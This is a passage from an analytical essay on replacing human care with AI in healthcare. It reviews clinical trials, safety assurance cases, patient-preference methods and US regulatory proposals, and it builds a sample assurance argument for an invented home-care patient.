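The strongest result on everyday abilities comes from the 2023 insulin trial that Medical Economics cites. Patients guided by a voice-based AI took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose, while at least half of those under ordinary care still hadn't reached it after eight weeks. The AI replaced clinicians here, but only for one narrow task with clear rules and a numeric target.

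These patients had their insulin under control sooner and no longer had to wait for a clinician. It is less clear whether they became better at managing it themselves. If the device breaks, a patient can carry on only if she has learned how her blood sugar responds to insulin, rather than just followed instructions. Researchers could test this by switching the AI off for two weeks at the end of a trial.

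Reminders seem to do less. The robot in the Tokyo trial reminded people to take their medicines, eat and keep appointments, but their confidence in managing their own health didn't improve significantly compared with people who had no robot. The participants were already independent, so perhaps they had little room to improve.

The most useful evidence on moving and washing comes from Japanese nursing homes, where the government has subsidised robots for years. The economists Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston surveyed homes about the robots they used for lifting, mobility and monitoring. Homes that adopted robots tended to employ more care workers and to have less trouble keeping them. They also reported fewer pressure ulcers and less use of physical restraints, both fairly direct signs of whether residents can move about.

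This is evidence against Sparrow and Sparrow's forecast that managers would use robots to cut staff, at least in a country with a severe shortage of carers. Because the staff were still there, it is evidence about robots assisting carers rather than replacing them. Homes also choose whether to buy robots, and a well-run home with money to spare might buy them and also look after its residents better for other reasons.

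The anthropologist James Wright, however, found that robots added work for staff in the Japanese care home where he did fieldwork (*Robots Won't Save Japan*, 2023). Staff had to fetch the robots, start them, clean them and keep an eye on residents who used them. They soon gave up on a lifting robot because wheeling it from room to room took time they would otherwise have spent with residents. One home can't refute a survey of many, but it shows that a home might need more workers partly to look after its robots, which a survey of staff numbers can miss.

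The type of machine probably matters too. A bed sensor needs little handling, and in a nursing home someone is nearby to respond to it. Mrs A has a similar sensor but no one nearby to respond.

When people with disabilities control a robot themselves, it can improve both their functional and relational capabilities. Henry Evans, an American who can't speak and can barely move after a stroke, worked with engineers to control a robot from a computer, and used it to shave and to scratch an itch without asking anyone for help. At a café in Tokyo, people who can't easily leave home because of illness or disability earn money by serving customers through robots they operate remotely, which also brings them into contact with strangers and colleagues. In both cases the robot does what its user wants done, though these individual examples don't show how many people would benefit. Mrs A, by contrast,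 doesn't operate her sensor, and it doesn't bring her into contact with anyone.

### Better decisions without measurably better health

Doctors' decisions are easier to measure than friendships, and the largest trial of AI in this area shows that decisions can improve without improving outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), the Kenyan trial that Ranji mentions, studied 16 clinics run by a private company, Penda Health. Clinical officers, who qualify to treat patients with a three-year diploma, do most of the work there. The researchers randomised 103 of them to use their usual electronic records with or without an AI tool, which read the notes as the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Patients never saw the tool and officers could ignore it, so it assisted the officers rather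 than replacing them.

The officers treated 9,691 patients. Experts who didn't know which officers had the tool reviewed 2,000 of the visits. Those with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and about the same advantage for treatment plans. The patients' results were much more alike:

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% |
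| Patient died or went into hospital | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Median satisfaction, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, the estimated odds of failure were lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The researchers' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, which rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

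Better advice has to change treatment before it can change anyone's health, and some of its effect was lost at each step. Experts judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but in the red alerts they reviewed, the officers fully followed it in only 20% and ignored it in 23%. Antibiotic prescribing for fever, probably an ingrained habit, didn't change. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients in primary care would have got better anyway, so even meaningful improvements in reasoning may have effects too small to measure. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take over 100,000 patients.

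The experts judged that officers' decisions about whether to follow the AI's alerts were unjustified 72% of the time. Emanuel and his co-authors could use the ignored alerts to argue that the human was the less reliable part of the system. But the AI's only information was what the officers had typed after talking to and examining the patient, so the trial doesn't show how it would have done without them. About 4% of its reviewed advice was also unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and without an officer nobody would have been there to stop it.

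*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of almost the same tool in the same clinics, covered 39,849 visits and found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. On its own, that would have looked like strong evidence that patients were better off. The randomised trial used GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken, and better advice might have a larger effect. The same habits would still be an obstacle, as would the fact that most coughs clear up on their own.

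Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription pilot, has evidence on diagnosis and treatment plans, which come well before any effect on patients' relationships or everyday abilities. In *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025) retrospectively compared the company's system with clinicians on 500 consecutive telehealth visits. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Experts who reviewed the cases where the AI and clinician differed preferred the AI in 36.1% and the clinician in 9.3%, and rated the rest equal. The company's founders co-wrote the paper, and the study used another language model for part of the judging.

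The agreement figures are impressive, but if a clinician prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic and the AI recommended the same one, that would count as a match. Agreement was much higher for treatments than for diagnoses, presumably because many minor illnesses have the same treatment, which also means the choice of treatment was often easy. The main measures don't include whether anyone recovered. The study supports letting Doctronic attempt similar cases under supervision, but it doesn't show that patients would do as well without a clinician.

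*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested Google's AI system AMIE with real patients, who talked to it before seeing a doctor in an urgent care clinic. Doctors said these conversations had probably or definitely changed what they did in 25 of the 44 consultations they rated, and thought the AI's preparation was somewhat harmful in one. This is useful evidence that AI can assist a doctor without obvious trouble, though the changes in what doctors did weren't necessarily improvements.

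A perfect clinical outcome would not by itself give patients company or help with everyday tasks. The right painkiller could end Mrs A's pain and still leave her at home all week, with nobody to practise the stairs with.

### What happens to clinicians' skills

People lose skills they don't practise, and clinicians get less practice when AI does part of their job. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. They seem to have got worse at spotting growths unaided after only a few months.

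The doctors were not randomised, so other changes, such as in their workload or the mix of patients, may have contributed to the fall of six percentage points. The fall is still large enough to take seriously, because missed growths can turn into cancer.

Emanuel and his co-authors treat deskilling as one reason why combining doctors with AI may give worse results than AI alone. They also cite experts' tendency to override algorithms even after hearing that the algorithm is more accurate. The deskilling argument works if the AI is always available and never needs checking. Otherwise deskilling is a reason against using AI alone, because the doctor who takes over when the system fails will be out of practice. If the doctors who spot-check Doctronic's renewals in Utah stop doing renewals themselves, they may gradually become less able to tell whether a renewal is right.

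Deskilling isn't inevitable. Clinical officers in Kenya told researchers that the tool made their reasoning more thorough, and a clinician who reads a good explanation of an error may not repeat it. Agweyu and colleagues raise the possibility of both deskilling and learning, and call for research on which designs encourage clinicians to think for themselves. Regular sessions without the AI would be one simple way to maintain skills and check whether they are declining.

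Almost all of this research concerns finding and treating disease. It doesn't examine whether nurses get worse at noticing that a patient is frightened, or at putting her at ease, when an AI handles most of the contact with patients. It seems plausible that they would. If Mrs A's nurse came only when the sensor raised an alarm, she would mostly see patients in a crisis and would know less about what Mrs A is like on an ordinary day.

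### What the studies rarely measure

None of these trials used a capability measure as its main outcome, although the ICECAP questionnaires have existed for years and take a few minutes to fill in. Adding the older people's version to the Tokyo trial would have shown whether participants felt more able to have the friendship they wanted, which is different from how lonely they felt that month.

The trials also left out patients' own goals. Researchers chose the outcomes for everyone: anxiety, loneliness, insulin doses or treatment failure. Some participants would have chosen the same, since people who volunteer for an anxiety trial presumably want less anxiety. But a student might have wanted to speak up in seminars, and a woman in Tokyo might have wanted her son to ring more often. Researchers could ask each person for two or three goals before randomisation and score them afterwards with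 goal attainment scaling. If they asked after randomisation, people who knew they were getting a robot might pick goals that a robot can meet.

The largest gap in the evidence is about staff time, which much of the case for AI depends on. Coeckelbergh hoped that machines would leave carers more time for the personal side of care. In Kenya, however, visits were as long with the AI as without it, and in the Tokyo trial the robot needed a staff of operators day and night. The best support for the hope so far comes from Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, who found that workers in care homes with robots spent more of their time on tasks that need a human touch. Those workers were still in the building, so any time the robots saved probably went to the same residents. A service that ends home visits can assign the saved time to other patients or other work.

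A fairly simple trial could settle Mrs A's case. The service could randomise patients like her to keep the nurse, to have the calls and sensor as well as the nurse, or to have the calls and sensor instead. After six months it would ask each patient how often she had seen or spoken to someone she knew and whether she had met the goals she set at the start, and have her complete a capability questionnaire. It would also record where the nurses' hours had gone. Mrs A might think her loss worthwhile if the service could show her that those hours went to patients who needed them more.

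## Building capabilities and patients' goals into safety assurance

A trial comparing the AI calls with the nurse would take at least six months, and the health service treating Mrs A, the invented patient, may want to decide sooner. It still needs to explain why the change is acceptable for her and what evidence would show that it isn't. Engineers do this with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. When the property is safety, they call it a safety case.

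### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case starts with a broad claim, such as "these calls are safe enough for people recovering from a hip fracture at home". The argument divides this into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test. One might be that the AI detects signs of infection, and the evidence might be a study comparing its calls with a nurse's examinations. Engineers often draw the case as a tree so that critics can point to a missing branch or one with weak evidence.

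*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire. Regulators set the goals and companies show how they meet them, which suits technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

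Safety cases can also become mere paperwork, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in 2006. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics see little robust evidence that requiring safety cases works, and that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible. Mrs A's service therefore shouldn't treat the existence of a safety case as evidence of safety. A good test of the case is whether someone who wanted to stop the replacement could find grounds in it for doing so.

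### Would losing the nurse count as harm?

A safety case covers only what its writers count as harm. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. England's health service has two standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Their 2018 versions define harm to a patient more broadly, as death, physical injury, psychological trauma, or damage to health or well-being. Under all three standards, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a risk combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood.

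The nurse's visits give Mrs A several things, and the definitions treat their loss differently:

| What happens when the visits end | Harm under ISO 14971? | Harm under the NHS standards? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees that her wound is infected | Yes | Yes |
| She becomes lonely and her health suffers | Yes, if someone makes the connection | Yes, if someone makes the connection |
| She becomes lonely but stays healthy | Probably not | Arguably, as damage to well-being |
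| She has no regular company but says she doesn't mind | No | Probably not |

Nussbaum's list adds most to the last row, because it counts falling below the threshold for affiliation as a loss even if the patient feels fine.

Even where the definitions allow it, a service could easily leave the loss of company out of its list of hazards. People who look for hazards tend to ask what could go wrong with a system, but Mrs A would lose her nurse when everything worked as planned. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider normal use as well as faults. However, a manufacturer could fairly reply that its product only makes phone calls and that the service chose to end the visits, so the hazard belongs in the service's own assessment under DCB0160.

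The service might then give the hazard a low score. The lowest severity level in the NHS standards covers minor psychological upset and inconvenience, and one missed chat would probably go there. But the loss is certain and continues every week, so scoring it as a single missed chat would underestimate both its severity and its likelihood.

ISO 14971 also defines benefit more broadly than harm to people. According to its notes, benefits can include a better quality of life, but its definition of harm to people covers only their health. A manufacturer could therefore count Mrs A's enjoyment of the calls as a benefit without counting her lost enjoyment of the visits as a harm.

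Patients could point out some of these omissions if asked. Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*, warn that experts miss hazards when they treat risk assessment as a compliance exercise and leave out the people affected. They add that low-risk systems may get too little attention, although several small risks can combine into a large one. The gradual loss of all Mrs A's visitors would be an example.

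Safety researchers have noticed the gap too. For *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators about an AI-controlled drug pump in intensive care. They concluded that safety work can learn a lot from other automated industries, but the effect of AI on the relationship between patients and clinicians needs more attention. One of the four patients said that many people accept whatever the NHS tells them is okay. Similarly, Mrs A's agreement to the calls might show only that she trusts her service.

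### An ethics case for an AI that phones patients

A team from the University of York and the company Ufonia has tried to build an assurance case that covers more than safety. The case is for Dora, Ufonia's AI system, which phones patients after cataract surgery to ask about their symptoms and decide whether they need to speak to a clinician. Dora was designed as a like-for-like replacement for routine clinical calls (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023, *Ethics in conversation*). Twelve NHS trusts had commissioned it by 2023, when it was in routine use for several kinds of call.

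Two studies provided most of the evidence on performance at that time. One, published in *eClinicalMedicine* in 2024, compared Dora's recommendations with those of an ophthalmologist who hadn't seen them. Dora flagged 94% of the patients who needed attention (sensitivity, 95% confidence interval 85 to 98) and correctly cleared 86% of those who didn't (specificity, 80 to 92). If 100 of every 1,000 patients needed attention, Dora would miss six of them at these rates and send 126 others to a clinician unnecessarily.

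The other study looked back at 1,015 consecutive calls. Patients answered and completed 742 of them, and 445 of those patients (60%) then needed no appointment with a clinician. That is 44% of everyone Dora phoned. The remaining patients still needed staff time, so a hospital that cut its staff by 60% based on the first figure would soon have too few.

Kaas and colleagues wanted to show that using Dora is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably object to it. They organised the argument around four principles from medical ethics, with transparency as a supporting fifth:

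- Beneficence: Dora benefits the people it affects.
- Non-maleficence: it causes no unjustified harm.
- Respect for autonomy: it doesn't unduly limit people's control over their lives.
- Justice: it distributes benefits, risks and limits on autonomy fairly.
- Transparency: people can see the assumptions and evidence behind the other claims.

Over four workshops, the team drew up lists of benefits, risks and constraints on autonomy for each group. This table selects from them:

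| Group | Benefits | Risks | Constraints on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Consistent follow-up, convenience, no travel costs | Missed symptoms, biased speech processing, leaked data, being unable to say all they want to | They may change how they speak, and they consent only by staying on the line |
| Clinicians | Less routine work, more time for skilled work | Less practice for trainees, burnout from seeing only hard cases, unclear legal liability | They can't individually refuse Dora, and can't easily step in once calls begin |
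| Hospitals | More capacity, lower costs | Problems joining up computer systems, complaints, legal claims | Not assessed |
| Ufonia | Profit and reputation | Legal, financial and security problems | Not assessed |

The team assessed autonomy only for patients and clinicians because these groups deal with Dora most directly. It checked whether Dora nudges people into behaviour they wouldn't endorse, deceives them, or bases its decisions on irrelevant facts. It also checked whether people can give informed consent and intervene. The team found no deception and thought Dora uses the right facts. Consent was weaker, but the team noted that patients often have limited choice over how a hospital organises their care, and that doctors must follow many protocols they didn't choose.

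This doesn't show that the constraints are acceptable, and neither does Coeckelbergh's comparison with hurried nurses. Kaas and colleagues don't settle what makes a constraint undue.

To judge fairness, they looked for three unacceptable situations: someone bears only risks, someone bears risks for a minimal benefit without compensation, or someone at immediate risk loses too much autonomy. They found no clear example, provided the constraints on autonomy weren't undue. They then discussed what would have to change before everyone could accept Dora.

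One suggestion from the discussion was that patients who have complicated needs or are socially isolated may need extra protection, such as the option of a call from a person or a number to ring with concerns. Another was that hospitals and Ufonia could reinvest some of their gains in staff. All of these proposals would help Mrs A, but a test of accuracy would not have led to any of them.

The team's other main concern was that clinicians might take the blame for errors they had little power to prevent, because Dora may phone 80 patients at once and nobody can listen to all the calls. Some evidence suggests that people blame clinicians more when an AI is involved. In a Brown University experiment described by Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), 56.3% of people sided against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed without AI.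 This rose to 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, and fell to 48.8% when people learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. Unlike a radiologist, who sees each flag, Dora's clinicians may know nothing about a call that went wrong.

### What patients' goals would have added

The workshop participants were the paper's authors, at least two of whom worked for Ufonia. Kaas and colleagues call their results interim and planned to invite patients, frontline clinicians and regulators to later workshops. The 2023 case therefore shows the benefits and risks for patients that experts identified, informed partly by a survey of 170 patients with an average age of 76. Those patients liked Dora, and their median score for how likely they were to recommend it was 9 out of 10.

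A high score shows that patients found the calls convenient, but it doesn't show what they hoped the operation would let them do. One person may want to drive at night, another to read to a grandchild or recognise neighbours in the street. If Dora's service had asked for these goals before surgery, a later call could have checked whether patients had reached them. A call that asks only about symptoms would miss a patient who has no pain or redness but still can't read as she had hoped, although Dora might not be the cause.

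Considering patients' goals would also have made the benefits more precise. Workshop participants counted having no travel costs as a benefit for patients, which it surely is for most of them. But for someone who lives alone, the trip to the eye clinic may be the only outing of the month. Asking patients what they would miss is an easy way to find such people. The socially isolated patients whom the team wanted to protect are the most likely to be in this position.

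The team had difficulty comparing different kinds of benefit and risk, because convenience, eyesight and a nurse's professional skill have no common unit. Asking patients helps a lot when the benefits and risks all fall on one patient. If Mrs A says she would give up the convenience of daily calls for one proper visit, the service knows how she ranks them without having to put a number on either. Asking patients doesn't solve the problem across groups, because a patient's priorities can't determine how much a nurse's training matters.

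A patient also loses less when one phone call replaces another than when a phone call replaces a visit. Even a perfect safety case for Dora wouldn't apply to Mrs A, whose nurse examines her and practises the stairs with her.

### The whole system and its fallback

Habli and colleagues include this kind of ethics case in a larger, four-part structure called the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. The ethics argument comes first and covers who benefits and who bears the risks. Below it, a system argument covers the whole service, including staff and equipment. The other two arguments cover the AI models themselves, one for models trained for a single purpose and the other for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

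The order makes sense because a good model can still be part of a bad service. For Mrs A, the model argument might show that the AI understands her when she says her leg is hot and swollen. The system argument has to show that someone then comes to look at it. The ethics argument has to show that she isn't bearing the risks so that the service can save money.

Their system argument has to cover conditions the designers didn't plan for as well as those they did. Engineers often handle this with a monitor that watches the AI component and switches to a simpler system if performance drops. A drone, for example, can fall back on conventional flight controls. In Mrs A's case, the fallback is the nurse. If the service has given all the nurse's hours to other patients, the monitor can detect a problem but has nothing to switch to.

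The monitor may not detect the problem either. Habli and colleagues note that it is hard to assess an image classifier while it is running, because nobody knows the right answers at the time. The same applies to a call in which Mrs A says she is fine. The service can compare the AI's conclusions with the nurse's findings only while the nurse still visits, so it should run both side by side for a while to learn how often they disagree.

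That period would also be a chance to study what the nurse does. Habli and colleagues describe a study of how intensive care nurses give drugs through a drip. The written procedure required a prescription first, but in emergencies nurses sometimes had to start on a doctor's word and get the prescription afterwards. An AI system that enforced the written procedure would have prevented this useful flexibility. Mrs A's nurse probably makes similar adjustments that aren't in the job description, such as staying longer when Mrs A seems low.

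Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose linking the evidence a system needs to how much it may do without permission. They distinguish five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the AI may do | Example for Mrs A |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Give information | Read out her exercise sheet |
| A1 | Give advice | Suggest that she sees someone about her leg |
| A2 | Prepare an action that a person must approve | Draft a request for a home visit, which a nurse confirms |
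| A3 | Act within set limits without approval each time | Book the visit itself |
| A4 | Manage care and adapt it over time | Decide how often she needs visits and change her exercises |

A level applies to one action in one workflow, so the same phone system could be at A1 for her leg and A3 for booking. For each grant of authority, Liu and Liu want an "autonomy safety case", which sets out the remaining risks and the evidence from the place where the system will operate. The service should reduce or withdraw that authority if the conditions supporting it fail. They also say that more autonomy is optional and that staying at A1 or A2 may be right.

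This is a good way to match evidence to the AI's authority, but it doesn't measure how much human care the AI replaces. Suppose the AI only asks Mrs A questions and sends her answers to a nurse, who decides what to do. The AI has minimal autonomy, yet Mrs A would no longer see the nurse. A service could truthfully report that a human makes every decision even if its patients had lost all human contact. The autonomy safety case would need a separate claim about who the patient still meets.

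Liu and Liu haven't tested the scheme in practice. They call for independent studies of whether people agree on the levels, how much work the scheme takes, and whether it affects care.

### How regulators use patients' preferences

Medical-device regulators already have a way to consider what patients want. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses patient preference information, which is evidence about which benefits, risks and other features patients find acceptable or would choose. The FDA issued guidance on it in 2016. A draft revision in September 2024 extended the idea to a device's whole life, from design to monitoring after approval. Companies decide whether to submit such evidence.

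Evidence about which risks patients would accept can affect a regulator's decision. In 2015 the FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant for people with obesity that sends electrical signals to a nerve, although the extra weight loss in the main trial had fallen short of the target. The FDA took into account a survey it had sponsored, in which a group of patients said they would accept the risks of such an implant for the amount of weight it was likely to help them lose.

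These surveys often ask people to choose repeatedly between two imaginary options. Researchers then estimate how much weight each feature carried. For Mrs A's service, the options could differ in how often a nurse visits and in the chance that a fall goes unnoticed for an hour. A simple model of the choices is:

U = av − br

Here U is how attractive an option is, v is the number of visits a month, r is the percentage chance of an unnoticed fall, and a and b are the weights the researchers estimate. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.6, each visit is worth 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 percentage points of risk, so patients would accept a risk up to 2 percentage points higher to keep four visits a month. These numbers are invented, but a real survey could provide such a figure to whoever decides.

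The survey would at least account for the lost visits and put them on the same scale as safety, but this would allow the trade-off that Nussbaum forbids. As with the ICECAP weights, the result is usually an average, which may not fit Mrs A. Researchers also choose which features to include. If they compared two brands of AI caller and left out the nurse, the survey would show which machine patients prefer, but not whether they prefer either one to the nurse.

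Preference surveys are therefore useful for deciding whether to offer a system at all. For Mrs A's care, the service also needs to know her goals, which she can state in her own words and change later.

### Rules on who may replace a clinician

In the United States, several groups are trying to write the rules for AI systems that do clinicians' work. Utah has gone furthest in practice, but more slowly than headlines suggest. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a practitioner was still authorising every request in the state's Doctronic prescription pilot in November 2026. Utah's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the programme in April, arguing that renewing a prescription requires reassessing the patient.

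On 24 November Utah's AI office published a draft law for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic reports that the draft sorts clinical AI into three classes: systems that assist a clinician, systems that act under a written protocol before a clinician reviews the result, and systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. The last two could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. That agreement would include regular audits and couldn't waive liability for malpractice.

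The best feature of the draft is its definition of meaningful review, which requires a licensed clinician to evaluate each output for the specific patient, with the power to change it, before the patient receives it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or giving a clinician too many cases to judge properly doesn't count. The next phase of Doctronic's pilot and the later phases of Nolla's acne pilot would therefore not meet the definition. The draft wouldn't make either pilot illegal, but nobody could describe those phases as supervised.

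Hospitals would also have to record which version of a tool they run, which patients they use it on, who may overrule it, whom they tell when it fails and who is legally responsible. This information is useful, but it doesn't include what else the replaced person did for the patient. A hospital could record all of this about Mrs A's calls without mentioning that she now sees nobody.

The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill that would license companies to provide care through AI, including care with no human supervision of individual cases. A company would start with a two-year provisional licence. To get a full licence, its AI would have to perform at least as well as a "reasonably prudent" human provider in the same or a similar specialty. The evidence could include error rates, performance in different groups of patients and results in real use.

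This is a reasonable standard for a task with a right answer. If a prudent nurse would have spotted the infection, the AI should too. But the standard compares the AI with the human only on clinical competence, accuracy and safety. A prudent nurse doesn't have to be good company, so an AI can meet the standard without being good company either. The bill also defines an adverse event narrowly, as death, serious physical or psychological harm, or serious risk of harm, including a failure to escalate care. Mrs A's lost visits would count only if the consequences became serious.

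Her system might not need a licence, because the bill exempts AI that advises patients about preventive, chronic or non-critical conditions, provided the patients decide what to do themselves. A weekly call about exercises and sleep could qualify, even though it might replace the only person she sees.

The bill requires companies to have malpractice insurance and a medical director and to report on performance every year, and it lets the state suspend a licence if the AI's safety gets worse. A fully autonomous service must tell patients that they may seek care from a human at any time. But that right does little for patients who have no nurse nearby, and the bill doesn't require the company to provide one. If a company closes, the bill's plan covers insurance and the transfer of patients' data within 72 hours, but not a replacement carer.

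One provision could make existing shortages a reason for further replacement. The state can limit how many patients a provisional service treats, but the limits don't apply to consenting patients whose physician attests that they can't get timely access to a suitable human clinician. This exemption would help someone in a remote area who would otherwise get no care. It would also apply if a health system had cut its nurses and its patients then couldn't see one.

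If the state does not decide on an application within 90 days, or 120 in some cases, the company automatically gets a temporary provisional licence after swearing that it meets the requirements. This puts the burden of delay on the regulator, whereas in an assurance case the developer has to make the argument first. *Healthcare workers warn*, published by AFT, a US union that represents some health workers, quotes nurses and physicians who object that the bill would erode the human relationships on which good care depends. The union has jobs to protect, but the bill's text supports the objection, since none of its benchmarks would detect such a loss.

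The AMA's governance framework of October 2026 uses similar language about evidence ("clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance") but reaches a different conclusion. Nonalgorithmic explains that the AMA would authorise an AI system for a defined function, while the Cicero bill would license the company as a provider. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that AMA policy also requires AI tools to work within a physician-led team, at the treating physician's direction, and to respect continuity of care.

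If every tool must stay under a treating physician's direction, no evidence could justify full replacement. The AMA may be right about that, but evidence can then only help determine how much an AI may assist. The rule also protects the physician's place in the team more clearly than the patient's human contact, since a physician could direct Mrs A's AI calls from an office without ever meeting her.

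Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior official at the FDA, rejects the comparison between AI agents and clinicians. An AI agent is "a technology product sold for profit", he writes, and can affect more people in a day than any clinician. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) reports that he wants regulators to consider the conditions in which people use an agent. A patient may come to trust an agent that adjusts her blood pressure medicine when her own physician recommends it, which is different from offering the same agent to everyone. This fits Mrs A's case, since the same phone calls could be harmless for a patient with a large family and harmful for her.

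Seven states take the simplest approach and ban AI therapy chatbots (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). A ban protects the relationship between patient and therapist without anyone having to measure it. But the patients on Therabot's waiting list had no such relationship to protect, and they did worse than those who used the chatbot.

| Rule | What it checks | What it leaves out |
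|---|---|---|
| Utah's draft law | Whether a clinician judged each output in advance, and who is liable | Whether the patient still sees anyone |
| The Cicero Institute's bill | Whether the AI does clinical tasks as well as a prudent human | Whatever the human did besides those tasks |
| AMA framework and policy | Evidence for each function, and a physician in charge | How much contact the physician has with the patient |
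| Bans on therapy chatbots | Whether the therapist is an AI | Whether the patient can get a human therapist |

None of these checks would tell a service whether Mrs A had reached her own goals.

### An assurance argument for Mrs A

The following case is for an invented patient, Mrs A, and its numbers are examples. Its main claim is that her service may acceptably replace her weekly nurse visits with AI calls and a motion sensor for the next six months. This claim depends on four smaller claims and fails if any of them fails.

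| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She stays above an agreed minimum for each capability that the change could lower | A nurse's assessment at the start, at three months and at six; a comparison of the calls with nurses' findings; a named person who visits her every week | She can no longer manage the stairs, the calls miss problems that nurses find, or the visitor stops coming |
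| 2. She does at least as well on her own goals as she did with the nurse | Goals she stated before anyone told her what was available, with a separate score for each; tests showing that the AI's advice responds to them | An important goal gets worse and stays worse, she says the recorded goals aren't hers, or the advice is the same whatever she wants |
| 3. She can get back to a person | Unannounced test requests; nurse hours set aside for this purpose; Mrs A can explain how to ask | A test request gets no answer, no nurse is free, or she is afraid to ask |
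| 4. The service will notice if a claim fails, and will restore the visits | Monthly checks by someone who doesn't run the AI service; a written stopping rule | Nobody reads the results, or the calls continue alone after the rule says to stop |

Claim 1 fails under the service's current plan, because the nurse is Mrs A's only regular visitor. The service has to find another visitor first, and Mrs A should have a say in who it is. She might prefer a neighbour she already likes over a trained volunteer.

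The medical part of Claim 1 needs evidence from many patients because serious misses are rare. A small pilot can show that Mrs A likes the calls but not that they are safe. When an event hasn't happened in n independent cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is roughly 3/n (the "rule of three"). So if the service follows 300 similar patients and the AI misses no emergencies, the true rate of misses could still be about 1 patient in 100. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, the service would need about 3,000 patients without a miss.

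The baseline for Claim 2 is Mrs A's scores with the nurse, which the service should record before the calls begin. A single bad month shouldn't defeat the claim, since a friend may be on holiday or it may be too icy to get to the shop. Two bad months in a row would be stronger evidence against it.

For Claim 3, the service could promise that a named nurse will ring Mrs A back the same day and visit within three days if she wants. It should test this by having someone make requests at awkward times and in the words patients use. "I don't want to bother anyone, but is the nurse about?" should work as well as pressing a button. Mrs A also needs to know that asking won't count against her or cost her anything, because someone who worries about being a burden may otherwise never ask.

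The stopping rule under Claim 4 might restore the visits within a week if any of these things happens:

- Mrs A asks for the visits back.
- The AI misses a serious problem.
- Her weekly visitor stops coming for two weeks and nobody replaces them.
- A goal she ranks as important is worse than it was with the nurse for two months in a row.

The first condition needs no further evidence, because she shouldn't have to prove that she is worse off. The other conditions protect her if she doesn't ask. The person who checks them should talk to her directly, because an AI's reports on how well its own calls are going are poor evidence of whether it should have replaced the nurse. If other patients also meet the conditions, the service should stop enrolling new ones until it knows why.

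The nurse's visits may not pass such a strict test either, and the service should assess them in the same way. But a poor result for the visits wouldn't justify replacing them with calls that also fail, because Claim 1 requires the calls to meet a minimum standard, not just match the visits.

The other likely objection is cost. A weekly visitor, three assessments, monthly checks and a reserve of nurse hours would use up some of the money the calls save. For Dora, one economic analysis found savings of about £2,550 over 92 follow-ups, or less than £30 per patient, which wouldn't pay for many visits. Mrs A's nurse costs more than a routine phone call, so her service may save more. The service should compare its expected savings with these costs before it starts. If the savings don't cover the visitor and the reserve, it can't afford to replace her nurse safely.
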